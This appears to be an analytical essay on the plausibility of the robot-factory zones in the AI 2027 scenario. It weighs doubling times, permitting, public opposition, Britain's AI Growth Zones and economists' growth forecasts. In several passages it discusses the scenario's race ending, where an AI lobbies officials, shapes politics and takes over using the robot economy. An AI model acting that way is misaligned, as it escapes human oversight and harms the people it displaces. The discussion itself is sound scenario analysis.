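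The story could still work if the superintelligences invent something during 2029 that copies itself much faster. The appendix does say that doubling times of a few weeks might eventually be possible. But a six-week doubling time would be an acceleration of 2.2 orders of magnitude, not 1.5, and it would have to arrive almost immediately. A yearly doubling fits the slowdown ending much better, because that ending doesn't require filling the ocean. Production in that ending reaches a million robots a month by mid-2028, which would lead to about 32 million robots by the end of 2029. That is one for every eleven Americans, enough to make robots commonplace.

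The takeover in the race ending may not require the robot economy to fill the ocean either. A robot that works around the clock puts in the hours of about four people, so 24 million capable robots could do the work of nearly 100 million people. This might be enough to keep the AI's chips, power plants and factories running without humans, though many of the story's robots are fixed machines that couldn't replace a worker so directly.

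### The zones in AI 2040

In July 2026 most of the same team published another scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. It mainly recommends that the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The team doesn't predict that governments will do this, but it does try to predict what would happen if they did.

The zones survive, but with nearly the opposite purpose. Instead of freeing AI-enabled industry from rules, the countries in the deal confine it to the zones so that they can monitor and limit it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a cap of fourfold annual growth on the production of robots and computing power. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots, and a permit for one more costs around $200,000. (Another summary, *AI 2027's Author Returns With a Plan to Change the Ending*, describes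 the cap as one doubling a year.)

A fourfold cap matters only if production would otherwise double in less than six months. The team therefore seems to expect an unrestricted robot industry to grow faster than the yearly doubling in *AI 2027*, at least while the industry is young.

Even with the restrictions, American output grows by slightly more than 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months. Binder estimates the same doubling time for factories that are staffed around the clock and subject to construction lags, although he counts only physical goods. Below the AI Futures Project's launch post, a reader quotes a footnote in which world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. The LessWrong reviewer thinks the forecasts are high, even though he expects weaker restrictions than the team wants. He guesses 30 to 60% a year, which would double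 the economy in about 1.5 to 2.6 years.

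## Whether governments and markets would allow it

Even a robot economy that could double every year would need land, electricity and permission to build. The argument that it would get them, pieced together from *AI 2027* and Scott Alexander's commentary on it, has four steps:

1. The United States and China are in an arms race, so a country that holds its AI back risks defeat.
2. Normal permitting is too slow for the race, but a government can suspend the rules in a few chosen places.
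3. Investors expect huge profits, and people who have lost their jobs need work, so money and labour flow to those places.
4. Both governments therefore open zones, and AI advisers help them deal with anyone who objects.

### Alexander's case

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as limited computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. If both kinds apply, change is gradual, taking decades. AI gets slightly smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the extra chips to get slightly smarter again. In the scenario, AI instead learns to use its computing power more efficiently and reaches superintelligence in about a year, while the world outside the datacentre stays much the same. It runs into regulations and building times only after that.

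Alexander calls zones a natural solution at that point. Governments could give the AIs some land, even a desert, and let them cover it with factories without worrying about the normal rules. He doesn't think zones could do everything. The first robots might have to come from existing car factories, staffed by people in an ordinary city such as Detroit, though a small zone could perhaps cover a few blocks there. The stage of the plan with the tightest deadline would then take place near residents who could object, a problem that building in a desert avoids.

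Alexander expects governments to agree because of the rivalry. If full automation brings growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation only 25%, he argues, delaying for more than a year or so is "slow-motion national suicide". But at those rates, the faster country would gain only 20% on the slower one in the first year, and it would need almost four years to double its relative size. Binder makes the same point with an economy that doubles its output every year, where a two-year head start means four times the production. The case for haste therefore depends on the doubling time, and at the slower growth rates in Alexander's example, a government could spend a year on hearings without falling far behind.

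Delay is also much less dangerous if both sides delay together. In the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027 in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he agrees with them. In the slowdown ending, the two countries sign a treaty only about two months after the zones start running. So even in the story, the arms race forces governments to accept the zones only because they first turn down a deal. That refusal is believable, but a different president might choose to negotiate.

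### Voters, courts and neighbours

In *AI 2027*, the public is hostile to AI well before the zones open. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in late 2026, and by October 2027 a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In March 2028, a month after the President announces the zones in the slowdown ending, most voters want AI to stop and OpenBrain's net approval rating is about −20%. The candidates promise a safety net, a tough line on OpenBrain's leaders, and some combination of safety and victory over China. The zones go ahead anyway, and in *Introducing AI 2027* Alexander summarises the plot as an arms race that pushes both countries towards full automation "over public objections".

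The timing makes this easier to believe, because the zones are running by May and the election is in November. Alexander thinks events would move too fast for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation. But if Congress has no time to restrict the zones, it has little time to authorise them either, and many US rules on land, pollution and building belong to states and cities. AI 2027 doesn't say which law lets the President waive them. It is more careful about an earlier step, in which he shuts down rival AI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. He does this under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, and a footnote explains that it works because the companies' leaders cooperate and don't sue. People living next to a new smelter would have no such reason to cooperate, and a court order could easily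 delay a site for longer than the three months the zones take to open.

The economist Bryan Caplan considers obstacles of this kind "especially insurmountable". In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he asks how the world economy could double in a year when it can take a decade to get building permits. He thinks an accumulation of small restrictions, like those that held back nuclear power, would be enough to hold back AI without a ban. He also doubts that AI could persuade regulators to give way, since there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be and the regulators could ask an AI how to resist.

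Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and gives excellent advice, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That level of skill seems too low, because nuclear companies have had lobbyists for decades and, on Caplan's account, they lost. But the zones have military urgency in their favour, which helped Willow Run get built and which a power company's lobbyist can't usually offer. At the other extreme, an AI that could persuade anyone of anything wouldn't need zones, because it could get permission to build wherever it liked.

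In the race ending, pollution becomes an issue only in 2030, but ordinary people might complain much sooner. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. In the story, governments keep people content with generous payments. These would help people afford a more expensive car, but there would still be fewer new cars to buy because converted factories had stopped making them.

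### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Governments have begun to create special zones for AI, but for datacentres rather than robot factories. Britain's AI Growth Zones are meant to get datacentres planning permission and electricity sooner. They speed up approval under the ordinary rules, whereas the zones in AI 2027 suspend those rules.

The UK government announced an AI Growth Zone for the North East of England in September 2025 and said it could attract up to £20 billion. A freedom of information request by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption showed that this figure was an official estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money. Ten large datacentres in the region had received planning permission six months before the announcement, and no more were planned. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a newsletter article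 by a critic of such zones who advised on the group's report, concludes that the zone simply renamed an existing project. A later zone in Lanarkshire, Scotland, looks more substantial on paper. Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) promises support for more than 3,400 jobs. The £300 million is still tiny compared with the trillions of dollars that flow into the fictional zones.

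Britain has had difficulties despite its government's enthusiasm for datacentres. In November 2026 the country's growth minister said they would go ahead as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). Businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministers' meetings on datacentres between July 2024 and June 2026, according to EuropeanPowell's article. This fits the scenario, in which officials listen to industry more than to the public.

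Electricity connections are harder to speed up. The national system operator has cut the queue for grid connections from more than 700 gigawatts to 283. But *Grid queue cut to 283 GW, but connection dates are slipping* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that 210 of the 340 projects promised a protected connection date were due to have the date or connection point changed, and these were the projects furthest along. The government has since announced a publicly owned body, Great British Grid, to speed up work on the network, according to *UK launches Great British Grid to speed-up connections* (Mishra, 2026).

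Britain's record is weak evidence of how fast a determined government could move, because Britain is not in an arms race and has no superintelligence to manage its building sites. It does show that permission and construction are separate sources of delay. Waiving a planning rule removes the wait for paperwork, but somebody still has to build the substation. A zone could avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating its own power, though it would then have to obtain the generating equipment in the same few months as everything else.

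### If one government refuses

Binder thinks regulation would slow the robot economy but not stop it. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States refused and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to keep the robots and AI systems out of every other country forever, despite the enormous potential gains. "Someone would say yes," he writes. He also discusses why competition makes slow growth hard to maintain in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on Forethought's podcast.

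This is a good argument that a robot economy would eventually appear somewhere, but a much weaker one that it would appear in 2028. Binder calls a few years' delay a rounding error, because nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but a delay that long would change the whole story of *AI 2027*. The scenario also starts with existing car plants, which can't move to another country, so a permissive country without such plants would have to build them first. Only two countries have AI good enough to run the zones at that point, which makes an agreement to refuse them easier to enforce than it would be a decade later. The same team's later scenario, *AI 2040*, relies on such an agreement.

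Binder also argues that governments have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped to keep them accountable. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their citizens, and full automation could put every government in that position. Public opposition to the zones would therefore be most effective at the beginning, while the zones still depend on human workers who could go on strike, so the very high salaries in the story look like a sensible precaution against that.

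### Whether the money would follow

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas doubt that the boom would be so large even if governments allowed it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They ask readers to think first about how rich a given growth rate would make a country. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles its income in 15 years, and 16.6% makes it ten times as rich. By the same arithmetic, doubling every year would make it about 33,000 times as rich.

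They don't base this on doubts about AI, since they think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They also accept that textbook growth theory allows yearly doublings, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally limits growth. But they think five conditions would all have to hold in practice:

- **Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.** It would have to spread far faster than it ever has, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).
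- **People keep spending heavily on what AI makes cheap.** They might instead spend more on scarce resources, or on services they want from another person.
- **Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.**
- **AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the economy's value.**
- **AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.**

The condition about spending is the least obvious. Economic growth is an average of each industry's growth, weighted by how much people spend on its products, so the factories' growth counts for less if falling prices shrink their share of spending. If factory goods make up 20% of spending and their output doubles in a year while everything else grows by 2%, the economy grows by about 22%. If the goods become so cheap that they make up only 5% of spending, the same doubling makes the economy grow by only about 7%.

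The zones avoid some of these problems. They don't have to automate hairdressing or child care. Most of their output goes into building more factories, and governments buy many of the weapons, so consumer demand hardly matters at first. Investors would still have to believe that somebody would eventually want what the factories could make. Cyberattacks look like a more serious threat to the zones than to an ordinary economy. By February 2028 in the slowdown ending, American attacks and the precautions against them are slowing Chinese AI progress by 40%. Factories where an AI directs every worker through a camera would be an obvious next target.

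Moll has bet $40,000 on his view. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and a partner lose if American GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three opponents, including the philosopher William MacAskill. At those odds, Moll's side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is below 20%. Someone could therefore rationally take Moll's side while being much less certain than "extremely unlikely" implies.

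### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Some of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI can do. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three possible paths to 2030, without giving odds for any of them, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. In the most extreme path, which they compare with accounts such as *AI 2027*, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. But their model leaves out politics and rapid progress in robotics, so it could not produce anything like the zones. It does suggest that displaced office workers would have good reason to take jobs on building sites, as they do in the story. Compared with a path without AI, wages end up 34% higher in physical and other non-office jobs and 11.5% lower in office jobs.

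In the growth model used in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth exceeds 30% a year only if machines take over roughly 50 to 70% of all tasks. The zones automate nearly everything inside their borders, so a forecast based on automating only half of office work can't rule them out.

A survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago is harder to dismiss. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and highly accurate forecasters what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. In their rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost, and robots can assist in any home or factory in the world. Such AI falls short of superintelligence but is close to what Binder needs for his yearly doubling. The experts still expected GDP to grow only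 about 4% a year, and the economists among them expected 3.5%. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay the use of such AI, and the respondents evidently expected long delays. Karger and colleagues did not ask them about an arms race in which governments try to remove those delays.

Another difference is that the forecasts are about GDP, which values output at market prices, while Binder counts physical output such as tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity. He doesn't convert his results into GDP because machines that make more machines would cause prices to collapse. A country could double its factories and drones with only modest GDP growth, but the additional drones would still worry its rivals.

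This explanation works better for the 2030s than for the zones' first year, when Binder himself expects the prices of physical goods to rise. Spending on new factories also counts towards GDP. Nor does the explanation fit the scenario, which describes GDP growth as "stratospheric" in 2028. If the economists' forecasts for the next few years are right, *AI 2027* is wrong about the zones, though the forecasts don't show that the zones are impossible.

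### Everyone else's technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains almost godlike economic and destructive powers while other people's ability to defend themselves barely changes, even though the story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

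He roughly estimates that, in a biological attack, cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, or 18-fold altogether. This would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that was already doing well.

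*AI 2027* partly answers Buterin's objection. In the race ending, Consensus-1 has no rival, and the new zones around the world belong to the same robot economy. Buterin recognises that his defences would fail if Consensus-1 ran everyone's security, could hack it, or controlled what people believed. His objection is therefore strongest against the assumption that nobody else keeps up. The objection also complicates Binder's reply. If many countries accept robots and have their own AI to run them, there would be many competing robot economies, which would be much harder for one AI to turn against humanity.

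Few critics have discussed the zones themselves. Buterin observed in July 2025 that most criticism of the scenario focused on how soon superhuman AI would arrive, and his own response never mentions the zones. Caplan, Moll and Imas argue about explosive growth in general, and even Alexander gives the zones only two short paragraphs. The arrival date may not deserve so much attention. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.
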